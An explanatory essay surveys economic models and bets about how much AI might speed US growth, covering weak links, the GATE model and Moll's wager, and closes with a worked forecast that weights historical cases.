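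Economists call the slow parts "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that if American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, total factor productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated, a measurement they call "heroic". When they simulate AI as a continuation of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19% over a few decades.

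*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that nothing about Jones and Tonetti's model is particularly "AI", since a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. This is a fair criticism of the first simulation, which assumes that AI resembles past automation and so cannot test whether it does.

Moll and Imas's fifth condition, explosive technological progress, also looks too strict. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth exceeds 15% even though faster research adds less than 1% to output. Decades of double-digit growth may require explosive technological progress, but a short burst seems possible without it.

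Moll has bet on his view. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level reached up to a year earlier. Because growth is measured from the peak, a recovery from a recession doesn't count. At these odds, each side breaks even on average if MacAskill's side has a 20% chance of winning.

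Moll's bet has a date and a number, which most forecasts of explosive growth lack, but its threshold is so high that he would win even with growth of 14%. A win would therefore not show that his baseline of 4% to 5% was right. Brynjolfsson and Gordon's bet has the reverse problem, because its threshold is so low that growth could exceed it without being explosive.

### The case for much faster growth

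The 30% at the top of Cunningham's range comes from *GATE* (2025), a model that Ege Erdil and colleagues built at the research group Epoch AI. In the model, investment in computing power lets AI do more tasks. AI works alongside people and raises output, some of which pays for more computing power.

Potlogea and Ho were surprised by how little automation the model needed to produce rapid growth. In the model, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating 50% to 70% of tasks. They then added three obstacles: developers who collect only part of the value they create, investors who doubt how far automation can go, and workers who cannot move to other tasks. With these obstacles, growth still reached 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

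They conclude that confident scepticism is hard to defend. GATE also includes weak links, since its settings imply an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, close to the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use. The two models also produce broadly similar growth once AI does about a third of all work. They differ mostly in when, or whether, AI reaches that share.

GATE is much less convincing on timing. Its default settings gave growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. Growth is that high because the model's optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Actual investment was far lower. Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations for the gap, including investors' uncertainty and the cost of automating physical work, but can't say which matters most. Erdil has also said he does not personally expect growth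 to average 30% over the next ten years.

Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* points out that most jobs involve acting in the physical world, and that people who predict explosive growth rarely explain in detail how AI will learn to do them. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a defender of rapid growth replies that double-digit growth has happened many times, in countries catching up with richer ones. Those countries could buy machines and copy methods that already existed elsewhere, whereas the United States would need AI to supply new methods as well as labour.

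### A worked forecast from past cases

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate how much AI will add to average annual growth in US output per hour from 2027 to 2046. Most of the numbers below come from past cases, but the weights are illustrative.

The first estimate is based on earlier general purpose technologies. Their shortest productivity lag was 18 years, from the Apple II to the computer boom. Counting from 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, the same lag would start the AI surge in 2038. The earlier technologies' peak contributions ranged from about 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points a year, so the estimate uses 1.0 for the surge. For the years before it, the estimate uses 0.2, about what computers added in the 1980s. Over 20 years, with eleven before the surge and nine during it, the average is 0.56 points. With electricity's lag of 37 years, the surge would not begin until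 2057 and the average would be only 0.2.

Software and internet services spread quickly after 2004 without a visible rise in productivity growth, so give them 0.1 points.

A change in the growth rate itself is harder to estimate. *Eureka all day long* (2025), a magazine article, puts world growth at 0.1% a year before 1700 and 0.5% in 1700–1820. A similar fivefold rise would take American productivity growth from 2% to 10%, an increase of 8 percentage points. The earlier rise took far longer than 20 years, so a forecaster has to assume that AI will raise growth much faster and choose a date for the change. If it comes at the start of 2037, the extra 8 points apply for ten of the 20 years and add an average of 4.0 points a year over the whole period.

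| Weight on general purpose technologies | Weight on software and internet | Weight on a new growth rate | Average added to annual growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.5 pp |
| 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.6 pp |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.2 pp |
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 2.2 pp |

Moving ten percentage points of weight from general purpose technologies to a new growth rate adds 0.34 points to the forecast. With the weights in the second row, raising the peak contribution from the bottom of the historical range to the top adds almost exactly as much. The weight on a new growth rate depends mostly on whether AI can automate research, so better evidence on that question would improve the forecast more than better estimates of what steam or electricity contributed.

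The averages can also be misleading. The 1.2 points in the third row combine an 80% chance of about half a point or less with a 20% chance of four points, so a finance ministry that planned for 1.2 would be wrong either way. It would do better to budget for half a point and make a separate plan in case growth reached 10%.
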